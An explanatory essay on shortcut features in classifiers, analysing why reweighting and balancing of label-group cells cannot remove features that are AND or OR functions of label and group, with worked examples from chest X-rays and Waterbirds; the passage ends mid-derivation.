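# Shortcut features that are logical functions of label and group, and why reweighting does not remove them

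## Labels, groups, shortcuts and what reweighting changes

A classifier is a program that learns to sort inputs into categories from examples that people have already sorted. It can reach high accuracy by using patterns that accompany the right answer. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of polar bears show snow, so a neural network that has learned only to tell grass from snow will sort most of these photographs correctly but misclassify a cow in a snowy field. Machine-learning researchers call such a pattern a shortcut or a spurious correlation. A common remedy is reweighting, in which the developer makes some training examples count more than others so that the background no longer carries information about the animal. Whether this works depends largely on how the shortcut gets into the input.

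### The four cells

The label, Y, is what the classifier must predict. In the example it is the animal, with Y = 0 for a cow and Y = 1 for a polar bear. The group attribute, Z, is a variable the classifier should not base its prediction on. Here it is the background, with Z = 0 for grass and Z = 1 for snow. In a medical application, Z might be the patient's sex or the hospital that took the X-ray. The two binary variables give four combinations, called cells: cow on grass, cow on snow, bear on grass and bear on snow. Many papers call the cells "groups", which is easy to confuse with the group attribute.

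*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) splits the input according to what each part depends on. The animal's pixels depend on the label and not on the background. They are the core feature, and ideally the classifier would use only them. The background pixels depend on Z and not on the animal. The input can also contain a mixed feature, which depends on both. One example is the fur colour of bears, which varies with their environment.

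Under the definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a correlation in the data becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. The correlation may exist in the world (waterbirds really do live near water) or come from sampling, as when every waterbird photograph in a collection carries a photographer's signature. Standard training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), does not discourage a model from using either kind. It looks for the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and it calculates that average without using Z. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) expect an ERM network to favour the background whenever the correlation is strong and the background is the easier feature to learn.

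### What counts as success

Average accuracy can be high even when a classifier relies on the shortcut, because the cells where the shortcut fails are usually rare. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any cell. A classifier that looks only at the background has a worst-group accuracy of zero, since it gets every cow on snow wrong.

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion that requires the classifier's output not to depend on the group attribute Z among examples with the same label. Schrouff and colleagues turn it into a score by computing the gap in average output between the two values of Z for each label, then averaging the two gaps, so a perfect score is zero.

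A robustness criterion must specify what may change after training. In a correlation shift, the association between the label y and the group attribute z changes, but the distribution of inputs x given both stays fixed. The new distribution has the form P(x|y,z) P′(z|y) P(y), where P′(z|y) can be anything. For example, cows may appear on snow far more often than before, but a cow on snow still looks the same. A classifier is risk-invariant if its expected loss is the same under every distribution of this form. A classifier that gives the same answer for every photograph is risk-invariant and also satisfies equalized odds, so Schrouff and colleagues ask for a risk-invariant model with the lowest achievable loss.

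### Balancing the cells

Class balancing makes the labels equally frequent, and group balancing does the same for the values of Z. Neither makes Y and Z independent, and balancing one can unbalance the other. Suppose a quarter of the examples have Y = 1, all of them with Z = 1, while a third of the remaining examples have Z = 1. Then half the data has Z = 1, but class balancing raises that share to two thirds.

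Joint balancing acts on the combination. Each example in cell (y, z) receives the weight

P(y) P(z) / P(y, z),

which is the share the cell would have if label and group attribute were independent, divided by the share it actually has. The fairness literature knows the same formula as the reweighing method of Kamiran and Calders. Cells that are rarer than independence would imply get a weight above 1, and cells that are too common get a weight below 1. For an invented set of 1,000 photographs, 600 of cows and 400 of bears, half of them on each background, the sums are:

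| Cell | Photographs | P(y, z) | P(y) P(z) | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, grass | 450 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 300 |
| Cow, snow | 150 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 300 |
| Bear, grass | 50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 200 |
| Bear, snow | 350 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 200 |

Before weighting, 70% of the snow photographs and 10% of the grass photographs show a bear. After weighting, 40% of each do, and the totals for each animal and each background are unchanged. Many papers instead make all four cells the same size, which also makes animal and background independent but lowers the share of cows from 60% to 50%.

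Weights on real data can be more uneven. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the usual task is to detect blond hair and the group attribute is sex. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, count 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men among 162,770 images. The formula gives each blond man a weight of about 7.3, while the other three cells get weights between 0.6 and 1.2. Reweighting cannot correct for an empty cell, because the cell has no examples to weight.

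### Four training methods that use the cells

Subsampling discards examples until every cell is as small as the smallest one. On CelebA that leaves 5,548 images, about 3% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues still measured a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% with subsampling, compared with 79.7% for ERM. Averaged over four standard benchmarks, worst-group accuracy was 78.8% with subsampling and 73.5% with ERM.

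Loss reweighting keeps all the data and multiplies each example's loss by the weight of its cell. Idrissi and colleagues used a close variant that draws examples from rare cells more often, and it averaged 78.4% on the same benchmarks. Reweighting is weaker in large networks because a network that can memorise every training example drives all the losses towards zero, and a near-zero loss multiplied by 4 is still near zero. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites an earlier finding that subsampling works in this regime but upweighting the minority fails. In a toy problem with many noise features, Idrissi and colleagues found that reweighting did succeed, but only if they stopped training early.

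Worst-group training, or group DRO (for distributionally robust optimization), adjusts the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. It computes the average loss within each cell and minimises the largest of these averages, so the weight moves towards whichever cell the model currently handles worst. Group DRO had the best average of the methods in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, 80.5%. Much of its lead came from one benchmark, MultiNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence contradicts another and negation words are the shortcut.

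Last-layer retraining uses the cells only at the end of training. A network consists of layers that compute features from the input and a final linear layer that turns the features into a decision. In Deep Feature Reweighting, the best-known version, the developer trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then replaces the final layer with one fitted on held-out data with equally many examples in each cell. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tried this on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM alone, 90.6% for group DRO, and 91.1% for ERM with a new last layer. Adding the new layer to group DRO brought no further gain. They conclude that ordinary training had already learned the core feature, and that group DRO mostly gives it more weight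 in the final decision. Idrissi and colleagues report 85.5% for ERM on the same benchmark, so the 68.8% baseline deserves some caution. The difference is probably because Idrissi and colleagues chose ERM's settings by worst-group accuracy and Izmailov and colleagues did not.

### How common balancing is

Recent counts come mostly from fairness software and medicine. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) reports that resampling was the most common way of treating data before training, used in 20.7% of GitHub repositories that use fairness libraries. Clinical researchers more often change the training procedure. Of the 267 papers in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* that tried to reduce bias, 176 changed the training procedure and 96 treated the data beforehand, 82 of them by resampling, reweighting or augmentation.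 A smaller review, *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, reports a similar split, with ten studies (29%) addressing bias before training and 21 (60%) addressing it in the design of the algorithm. None of these counts separates joint balancing from the simpler kinds.

Methods papers still treat balancing as a serious baseline. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* describes resampling and reweighting as competitive on common benchmarks, fast, and free of extra settings to tune. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, however, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting as established baselines with little data and tiny minority cells, and found that methods using explanations of the model's decisions generally did better. They also found that a validation set with so few minority examples is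 unreliable for choosing a model, which hurts every method that depends on tuning.

Reweighting can also do harm even without a shortcut. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated medical data in which one group truly had more cases of a disease. When that group was also the smaller one, reweighting raised its rate of missed cases by 6 percentage points but barely changed overall accuracy. This happened because the weights push predictions towards equal rates for groups whose true rates differ.

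### A shortcut that balancing removes

Balancing does best when the shortcut depends on the group attribute alone. Schrouff and colleagues built such a case from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The label records whether the digit is below 5 (Y = 0) or not (Y = 1), and matches the true digit 98% of the time. They replaced the top of each image with coloured noise, red for Z = 0 and blue for Z = 1. Red noise appears in 95% of the images with Y = 0 and in 10% of those with Y = 1. (The paper's main text has the conditioning the wrong way round, which would give the two labels probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 among red images, a total of 1.05. The appendix has it right.)

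A rule that used only colour would be correct on 92.5% of these images, and on half of the images in a test set where colour and label are unrelated. The convolutional network that Schrouff and colleagues trained on 30,000 of these images did only slightly better than that rule, at 93.7%. When colour and label were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 71.7% and its worst-group accuracy was 38.0%. The paper's formula for worst-group accuracy takes the minimum over the two colours only, but the other colour would then need an accuracy above 100% to produce the 71.7% average, so the 38.0% must be the minimum over the four combinations of colour and label.

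Training on 30,000 jointly balanced images instead raised accuracy on the unrelated test set to 0.880 and worst-group accuracy to 0.836, and shrank the equalized-odds gap from 0.539 to 0.018. The average accuracy is weak evidence of robustness by itself, because the balanced training data and the test data follow nearly the same distribution. The results for individual cells and the network's internal representations are better evidence. A linear classifier could recover Z from the last layer before the output with an accuracy of 0.996 after the original training, but only 0.486 after balancing, which is no better than guessing. The network had apparently stopped encoding the colour.

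A short calculation explains the success. Let P be the original distribution, Q the distribution after weighting, and S a feature of the input, here the colour. Then

Q(s|y) = Σ_z P(s|y,z) Q(z|y).

By the ordinary rules of probability the first factor should be Q(s|y,z), the distribution of the feature within a cell of the weighted data. But a weight w(y,z) multiplies every image in a cell by the same number, and the number cancels:

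Q(s|y,z) = P(s,y,z) w(y,z) / (P(y,z) w(y,z)) = P(s|y,z).

Weighting the cells therefore changes only the second factor, Q(z|y), which is how often each value of Z occurs with each label. In the MNIST example, that is enough to make the colour independent of the label. The colour depends on Z but not on the label, so P(s|y,z) = P(s|z), and joint balancing makes Q(z|y) equal to Q(z). The sum is then the same for both labels, with red noise in about half the images with Y = 0 and about half of those with Y = 1. If the colour also depends on the label, for instance because it is the OR of label and group, the first factor still differs between the two labels, and no weighting of the cells can change it.

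## Shortcuts that are the AND, OR or XOR of label and group

The coloured noise in the MNIST example depended only on the group attribute. A mixed feature S depends on the label as well. The simplest mixed features follow a fixed rule, S = f(Y, Z), where f turns the two binary values into a 0 or a 1. S then has the same value for every example in a cell, so a small table describes it completely:

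| Label Y | Group attribute Z | Y AND Z | Y OR Z | Y XOR Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

AND is 1 only when the label and the group attribute are both 1, OR is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and XOR (exclusive or) is 1 when they differ.

These functions cover every binary mixed feature. Of the sixteen ways to put a 0 or a 1 in each of the four cells, six ignore the label, the group attribute or both. Eight of the other ten give one cell a different value from the other three, as AND and OR do. The last two are XOR and its opposite, which is 1 when the label and group attribute agree. Any of the ten can be turned into AND or XOR by swapping the names of the values 0 and 1 for the label, the group attribute or the feature, in some combination, so any result for those two applies to all ten after the same renaming.

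### Where such features arise

Chest X-rays provide a well-documented example of AND. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Let Y be 1 if the patient has a pneumothorax and Z be 1 if treatment has begun. The X-ray shows a drain when both are 1. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) reports that more than 70% of the pneumothorax cases in one dataset from Majkowska and colleagues had drains. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model detects, fell by 13.2% on images without drains. Patients without drains are also the ones who most need the diagnosis. A drain means that treatment has begun and the risk of harm is much lower, as *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) points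 out.

As an example of OR, suppose a hospital uses a portable machine to X-ray every intensive-care patient. On other wards, it uses the machine for all patients with pneumonia, who are too ill to stand, and for no one else. If Y is pneumonia and Z is intensive care, an image has the look of a portable X-ray exactly when Y OR Z is true.

Developers can create an XOR feature themselves while trying to balance their data, as Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) explain in *From Fake to Real*. Suppose most photographs of landbirds show land and most photographs of waterbirds show water. A developer fills the two rare cells with generated pictures of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Image generators leave faint traces in their pictures, and a network may learn to detect them. With Y = 1 for a waterbird and Z = 1 for water, the traces appear only in pictures where Y and Z differ, and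 in all of those except the few real photographs.

### What the feature reveals when the cells are equal

Suppose the developer has made all four cells the same size. Under AND, S = 1 occurs only in the cell with Y = 1 and Z = 1, so every example with S = 1 has Y = 1. S = 0 covers the other three cells, and only one of them has Y = 1, so the probability of Y = 1 is 1/3. Under OR, S = 1 covers three cells, and two of them have Y = 1, so the probability is 2/3, while S = 0 occurs only with Y = 0. Under XOR, each value of S covers one cell with Y = 0 and one with Y = 1, so the probability is 1/2 for both values.

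Mutual information, I(Y;S), is the average number of bits by which knowing S reduces the uncertainty about Y, so it gives a common scale for comparing the three shortcuts. A label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has one bit of uncertainty. Under AND, seeing S = 1 removes all of it. Seeing S = 0, which happens for three quarters of the examples, leaves odds of one to two that Y = 1, or 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, so I(Y;S) is 0.311 bits.

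| Feature | P(Y=1) given S=1 | P(Y=1) given S=0 | I(Y;S), bits | I(Y;S) given Z, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1/3 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| OR | 2/3 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| XOR | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The last column gives the information that S adds about the label once Z is known. Under AND, S is always 0 when Z = 0 and equals the label when Z = 1, so it determines the label for half of the examples. Under OR, S equals the label when Z = 0 and is always 1 when Z = 1, so it again determines the label for half of them. Under XOR, S equals the label when Z = 0 and is its opposite when Z = 1, so S and Z together determine the label for every example.

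Information theorists get the same figures when they measure how much information each input of a logic gate gives about the output. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) gives 0 bits for each input of an XOR gate and 0.311 bits for each input of an AND gate. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls XOR the canonical example of synergy, which is information that the inputs provide only together.

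Researchers do not agree on how to divide the total of 0.811 bits for AND. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) assigns 0.311 bits to each input separately and the remaining 0.189 to synergy. The partial information decomposition, one of the methods that *Multivariate information measures* compares, treats the 0.311 bits as redundant between the inputs and counts 0.5 bits as synergy. S carries 0.311 bits about the label under either method.

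Nor does the feature have to follow its rule exactly. Schrouff and colleagues work out a noisy OR, in which S is 1 with probability p in the three cells where OR is 1 and with probability q in the fourth. With equal cells,

P(Y=1 | S=1) = 0.5p / (0.75p + 0.25q).

For p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, this is 0.66, barely below the 0.67 of the exact rule. An example with S = 0 has Y = 1 with probability 0.09 instead of 0, so a little noise leaves most of the shortcut in place.

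### No weighting of the cells removes AND or OR

For AND and OR shortcuts, no other choice of weights does better than weighting the four cells equally, provided that every cell keeps some weight.

Let q(y,z) be the share of cell (y,z) after weighting, with all four shares above zero. S is independent of Y only if S = 1 is equally common at both labels, that is, if

Q(S=1 | Y=1) = Q(S=1 | Y=0).

Under AND, no example with Y = 0 has S = 1, so the right-hand side is 0. The left-hand side is the share of examples with Z = 1 among those with Y = 1,

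q(1,1) / (q(1,0) + q(1,1)),

which is above zero because q(1,1) is. The two sides cannot be equal. Under OR, every example with Y = 1 has S = 1, so the left-hand side is 1. The right-hand side is q(0,1) / (q(0,0) + q(0,1)), which is below 1 because q(0,0) is above zero.

The argument applies however the developer chose the weights, as long as none reaches zero. It covers class balancing, joint balancing, subsampling and the changing weights of group DRO.

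Weighting can still weaken the dependence. Suppose the data has equally many examples of each label, and the group attribute matches the label 90% of the time. An AND feature then appears in 90% of the examples with Y = 1 and carries 0.758 bits of information about the label. After joint balancing, it appears in 50% of those examples and carries 0.311 bits. A smaller weight on the cell with Y = 1 and Z = 1 would lower the information further. But P(Y=1 | S=1) remains exactly 1 whatever the weights. If only patients with a pneumothorax ever have drains, every patient with a drain in a reweighted sample has a pneumothorax, however few drains the sample contains.

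To make an AND feature independent of the label while keeping both labels, the developer has to set q(1,1) to zero, which means discarding every treated patient with a pneumothorax. This removes all drains from the data but brings back an ordinary shortcut, because none of the remaining treated patients has a pneumothorax and any other sign of treatment now rules it out. To make the label and group attribute independent as well, the developer must also discard the treated patients without a pneumothorax, leaving only untreated patients. For an OR feature, the same reasoning leaves only the group with Z = 1, which is intensive care in the pneumonia example.

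This remedy discards one whole group, which is half of the data if the cells are equal in size. The remaining training set also contains no drains, so it doesn't determine how the classifier will respond to one later. For an XOR feature, the same remedy would make S a perfect predictor of the label, because within a single group S is either identical to the label or its exact opposite.

Continuous features behave similarly. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a family of distributions in which the label Y is a standard normal variable, the group attribute Z is aY plus noise, and one feature is Y − Z plus noise. The feature's covariance with the label is 1 − a, where a sets how closely the group attribute follows the label.

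Balancing corresponds to a = 0, where the covariance is 1, so the feature still predicts the label. The covariance is zero only at a = 1, where the group attribute follows the label closely. For larger a it becomes negative, so a model that learned the positive relationship would be misled. (The paper gives a = −2 as its example of a negative correlation, but the covariance there is 3. The sign does turn negative at a = 2.)

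### XOR can pass every pairwise check

An XOR feature can become independent of the label without the loss of any cell. When Y = 1, S = 1 means Z = 0, and when Y = 0, S = 1 means Z = 1. The condition for independence is therefore

Q(Z=0 | Y=1) = Q(Z=1 | Y=0).

In the earlier set of 1,000 photographs, 12.5% of the bears stand on grass and 25% of the cows stand on snow, so an XOR feature would be somewhat more common among cows. After joint balancing, both figures are 50%, so the correlation disappears.

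That worked because each background appeared in half of the photographs. Joint balancing makes Y and Z independent but keeps the original share of each value of Z, so the condition reduces to Q(Z=0) = Q(Z=1) = 1/2. If P(Z=1) is 0.2 instead, the feature S equals the label in the 80% of examples where Z = 0. With equally common labels, S then carries 0.278 bits about the label, nearly as much as an AND feature carries with equal cells. If P(Z=1) is 0.8, S is the opposite of the label in 80% of the examples, which is just as informative. Making all four cells the same size removes the correlation in both cases.

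Puli and colleagues use the weight P(y)/P(y|z), which is another form of the joint-balancing formula, and note that their results do not depend on the shares of the values of Z as long as all of them are above zero. Under their theory, a feature fails if the group attribute still gives information about the label once the feature is known, and XOR fails for all such shares. But the shares matter if one only checks whether S correlates with Y, because the same XOR feature can look like a strong predictor in one balanced dataset and like noise in another.

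Severely unbalanced data can also satisfy the condition. Puli and colleagues trained on a version of Waterbirds in which 90% of the waterbirds were on water and 90% of the landbirds were on land. An XOR mark added to these images would appear on 10% of each kind of bird. It would be uncorrelated with the label even before any balancing, so a developer who tested features one at a time would have no reason to suspect it.

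The remaining dependence is joint. Since S is 1 exactly when Y and Z differ, the label is the XOR of S and Z in every example, and therefore in every weighted sample. With equal cells, the three variables are pairwise independent, but any two determine the third. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) gives a continuous counterpart in which two variables are independent normals and a third records only the sign of their product. Each pair is again independent, and the first two determine the third. The example comes from work on intersectional fairness, where a model's output may be unrelated to gender and to ethnicity separately but still depend on their combination. The paper adds a correction term to its fairness penalty to account for joint dependence as well.

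The claim that no balanced sample breaks the dependence is therefore true of AND and OR features, for any weighting that keeps all four cells. A balanced sample can make an XOR feature independent of the label, but the label still depends on the feature and the group attribute together. This matters because a network usually has both as input. The background is in the picture along with the mark, and the network can combine them, although a linear rule on S and Z cannot get all four cells right.

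Balancing even increases the information that S adds once Z is known, which equals the uncertainty about the label given Z. In the 90% version of Waterbirds, the mark adds 0.469 bits, because the background already predicts the label correctly for nine birds in ten and the mark only helps with the tenth. After balancing, the background alone does not predict the label, so the mark adds a full bit.

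When the label (bird type) and group attribute (background) usually agree, an XOR feature is present only in the minority cells, where they disagree. Developers upweight examples from these cells to discourage the classifier from relying on the background. But the classifier can still predict from the background and reverse its prediction whenever the XOR feature is present. It is then right in all four cells, including the worst one, without using the bird's features.

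The generated bird pictures show how this could arise in practice. If a dataset has 1,000 real waterbirds and 1,000 real landbirds, with 95% of each on the usual background, making the cells equal requires adding 900 generated waterbirds on land and 900 generated landbirds on water. Each cell then has 950 pictures, and generated pictures make up the same share of both kinds of bird. But every generated picture on land shows a waterbird, while only 5% of the real pictures on land do.

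Qraitem and colleagues prove that if the real data associate different backgrounds with different labels, no added set of generated images can make the label independent of background and source (real or generated) taken together. Added images do not change the real ones, among which the background still predicts the label, so some dependence remains even if the generated set is itself balanced. The theorem assumes that the developer keeps all the real images. The remaining dependence may be small, and a network can exploit it only if it can tell generated images from real ones. Qraitem and colleagues used diffusion models to generate images, and they cite work by Corvi and colleagues that found detectable fingerprints in the output of such models.

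### Weights that also depend on the feature

If S is an exact function of the label Y and group Z, a developer who can observe S gains nothing by using it in the weights, for example by giving more weight to examples in which S predicts the wrong label. The three binary variables have eight possible combinations, but an exact rule leaves four of them empty, and weighting cannot fill them. Because Y and Z determine S, a weight that depends on all three variables is equivalent to a weight on the four original cells, so the earlier results still apply.

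Real rules often have exceptions. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) sorted chest X-rays by pneumothorax and by drain and had images in all four combinations, including drains without a pneumothorax, which can occur when the lung has re-expanded but the drain is still in place. They could therefore build test sets with all four combinations equally common, which would be impossible if drains followed the AND rule exactly.

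CheXpert, one of their two sources, has no drain labels, so to observe S they trained a separate network to detect drains, using labels other researchers had made for a subset of the images. On a balanced set of 60 images, the network reached an AUROC (the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.84. They then kept only the images with the most confident predictions and chose one per patient, preferring those with a pneumothorax and those that broke the usual pattern. The test data contained 100 images.

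This balancing reduces the effective sample size by an amount that depends on how often the rule fails. Suppose a random fraction ε of the examples in every cell have the wrong value of S. Weighting makes both values of S equally common in each cell if the examples that follow the rule get weight 1/(2(1−ε)) and those that break it get weight 1/(2ε). The average weight is 1.

Unequal weights make estimates less precise. If all examples are equally variable, the variance of a weighted average is proportional to the sum of the squared weights divided by the square of their sum. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same variance. As a share of the full sample, it is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. Here the average squared weight is

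(1−ε) / (4(1−ε)²) + ε / (4ε²) = 1/(4(1−ε)) + 1/(4ε) = 1 / (4ε(1−ε)),

so the effective share is 4ε(1−ε). For ε = 0.5, when S is pure noise, nothing is lost. For ε = 0.05 the effective sample is 19% of the data, and for ε = 0.01 it is 4%. The formula is the same for AND, OR and XOR, because it depends only on how often the rule fails. Discarding examples is more costly than weighting them. Keeping all the exceptions and an equal number of rule-following examples from each cell retains a share 2ε of the data, which is 10% for ε = 0.05.

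If the cells are unequal, this loss adds to the loss from joint balancing, and the shares of the sample that remain after each multiply. The weights in the table of cows and bears reduce 1,000 photographs to an effective 583. If those photographs also contained a mixed feature with ε = 0.05, equalizing it as well would leave about 111. The cell of bears on grass has only 50 photographs, so two or three of them would be exceptions. Each would receive a weight of 40, and together they would carry half of the cell's weight.

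Exceptions in real data may not be random, in which case the formula can be too optimistic. Some patients have a drain without a pneumothorax, but a patient whose treatment has not begun cannot have a drain, however many X-rays the developer collects. So no weighting that keeps untreated patients and some images with drains can make the drain independent of label and treatment jointly. Making it independent of the label alone is easier, because that requires only some patients with a drain and no pneumothorax and some with a pneumothorax and no drain. Kina and Petersen had both kinds of patient.

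Balancing directly on the mixed feature may also affect fairness. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a pneumothorax classifier performed significantly differently for men and women when drains had their natural distribution (p < 0.001), but not when the data were balanced by drain (p > 0.1). The paper concludes that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap between the sexes. The second result alone is weaker evidence than it looks, since balancing usually shrinks the effective sample, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

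Treating the feature as one more attribute to balance also multiplies the number of cells. For the generated pictures, Qraitem and colleagues count twice as many combinations of background and source as backgrounds, and report that this makes training harder and lowers performance. Some of the new cells contain few or no pictures. In the example with 1,000 real birds of each kind, there are only 50 real waterbirds on land and no generated waterbirds on water.

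## What the best classifier learns from balanced data

A classifier trained on balanced data may fail because it had too few examples or because training found a poor solution. Suppose instead that the developer has unlimited data with four equal cells and a perfect learner, so that any remaining failure comes from the data. For each input, this learner outputs the exact probability that Y = 1 among balanced examples with that input.

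This output also minimises the average log loss, a standard training loss for classifiers. The log loss of a prediction is −ln of the probability it gave to the correct label. If the labels are equally common, the best classifier without access to the input always outputs 1/2, and its loss on every example is −ln(1/2) = 0.693 nats, or one bit. A classifier with an average loss above 0.693 is worse than this baseline.

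### Unequal predictions for equal groups

In the noisy OR example of Schrouff and colleagues, S is the entire input. The best outputs follow from p and q, the probabilities that S = 1 when OR is 1 and when it is 0:

f(1) = 2p / (3p + q) when S = 1, and f(0) = 2(1−p) / (4 − 3p − q) when S = 0.

In the group with Z = 1, OR is always 1, so S = 1 has probability p. In the group with Z = 0, OR equals the label, so S = 1 has probability (p+q)/2. The average outputs are therefore

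Z = 1: p f(1) + (1−p) f(0)

Z = 0: ((p+q)/2) f(1) + (1 − (p+q)/2) f(0)

and their difference simplifies to (p−q)² / ((3p+q)(4−3p−q)). This is above zero unless p = q, in which case S carries no information at all. (Schrouff and colleagues also require f(1) and f(0) to differ, but that follows from p ≠ q.)

Under the exact rule (p = 1 and q = 0), the classifier outputs either 2/3 or 0. Its average output is 2/3 for Z = 1 and 1/3 for Z = 0, although half of each group has Y = 1. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, the averages are 0.63 and 0.37. Demographic parity is the fairness criterion that a classifier's output should not depend on the group attribute. This classifier violates it even though the label and group attribute are independent in the training data.

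In the hospital example, where S is the look of a portable X-ray, the classifier outputs 2/3 for every intensive-care patient, with or without pneumonia. On the other wards, it outputs 2/3 for patients with pneumonia and 0 for everyone else. It therefore overestimates the rate of pneumonia in intensive care and underestimates it elsewhere, and the two errors cancel in the overall average. If the hospital diagnoses pneumonia whenever the output is above 1/2, it misdiagnoses every intensive-care patient without pneumonia, so worst-group accuracy is zero.

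Real inputs also contain a core feature, which reduces the gap. Suppose a core feature matches the label 90% of the time in every cell and is otherwise unrelated to S. When S = 1, the best output is 0.95 or 0.18, depending on the core feature. When S = 0, it is still 0. The group averages become 0.56 and 0.44, so the gap falls from 0.33 to 0.13. The gap closes only if the core feature is always right.

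### When label and group become correlated again

Now suppose we apply this classifier, whose only input is the exact OR feature, to a population in which label and group attribute are correlated. The labels are still equally common, and r is P(Z=1 | Y=0), the share of patients without pneumonia who are in intensive care.

Every example with Y = 1 has S = 1 and gets an output of 2/3, for a loss of 0.405. Examples with Y = 0 and Z = 1 also get 2/3, which leaves only 1/3 for the correct label and gives a loss of 1.099. Examples with Y = 0 and Z = 0 get an output of 0 and have no loss. The average is

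½ × 0.405 + ½ × r × 1.099 = 0.203 + 0.549r.

The classifier's loss is 0.477 on balanced data, where r = 1/2, and ranges from 0.203 at r = 0 to 0.752 at r = 1, so the classifier is not risk-invariant. Once r passes about 0.89, it does worse than a classifier that uses no features. That is a severe shift, because nearly nine in ten patients without pneumonia would have to be in intensive care.

Without balancing, a much milder shift would push the loss above 0.693. If the group attribute matches the label in 90% of the training examples, the best output for S = 1 is 10/11 and the loss is 0.048 + 1.199r, which passes 0.693 at r = 0.54. At r = 0.9 this classifier has a loss of 1.13, compared with 0.70 for the classifier trained on balanced data.

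A more cautious classifier would output 1/2 for S = 1 and 0 for S = 0. Its loss is 0.347(1+r), which never exceeds 0.693, but on balanced data its loss is 0.520, compared with 0.477 for the best classifier. The cautious outputs also minimise the largest average loss in any cell, which is the aim of group DRO. Worst-group training can therefore protect against the worst shifts here, although the loss still varies with r.

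If the input includes the 90% core feature, the balanced classifier's loss is only 0.110 + 0.238r, so a classifier with no input is too easy a comparison. A classifier that uses only the core feature has a loss of 0.325 under every correlation shift. The OR feature makes the balanced classifier worse than that once r exceeds about 0.91.

### When the input also shows the group

So far the classifier's input has not included the group attribute, although real images often show it. Suppose the input now includes the exact value of Z, along with S.

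Under OR, S determines the label when Z = 0 but is uninformative when Z = 1, so the best classifier outputs 1/2 whenever Z = 1. Its loss is 0.693 on each of those examples and zero on the rest. The average loss is 0.693 times the share of examples with Z = 1, so it varies with the shift but never exceeds 0.693. Under XOR, S and Z together determine the label, so the loss is zero under every correlation shift.

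The table compares the four cases, with s standing for P(Z=1 | Y=1). The gaps in the last two columns are for balanced data.

| Feature | Group attribute | Loss under shift | Gap in average output | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | hidden | 0.203 + 0.549r | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| OR | visible | 0.347(r + s) | 0 | 1/2 |
| XOR | hidden | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | visible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving the classifier the group attribute as an input removes the OR feature's violation of demographic parity but widens the equalized-odds gap. The average output is now 1/2 in both groups, but the classifier predicts the correct label with certainty for patients outside intensive care and outputs 1/2 for everyone in intensive care, whether or not they have pneumonia.

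Giving a classifier the group does not reduce its loss under every shift. If all patients with pneumonia are in intensive care and no one else is, then s = 1 and r = 0. The classifier given the group then has a loss of 0.347, while the one without it has a loss of 0.203.

### Why independence in the data is not enough

Puli and colleagues give a condition that explains the limit of 0.693. Balancing makes the label and group attribute independent, but they can become dependent again given the input. Under OR, the probability of Y = 1 given S = 1 is 2/3, but it rises to 1 if Z = 0 and falls to 1/2 if Z = 1. A portable X-ray has two possible explanations, pneumonia and intensive care, so learning that the patient is in intensive care makes pneumonia less likely.

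A representation r(x) is any function of the input x, such as one of its features or the sum of two. Puli and colleagues call it uncorrelating if, on balanced data, the group attribute gives no further information about the label once r(x) is known:

Q(y | r(x), z) = Q(y | r(x)),

where Q is the balanced distribution. They prove that a classifier trained on balanced data with only an uncorrelating representation as input is at least as good as one that sees nothing, under every correlation shift. The proof assumes that the frequencies of the labels do not change.

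The reason is easiest to see one cell at a time. Because z adds nothing, the classifier's output can be calculated within any one group:

Q(y | r) = P(y) P(r | y, z) / M(r | z), where M(r | z) = Σ_y′ P(y′) P(r | y′, z).

M is the distribution of the representation in group z if the labels there had their usual frequencies. The average loss in cell (y, z) is then

−ln P(y) − KL( P(r | y, z) ‖ M(r | z) ).

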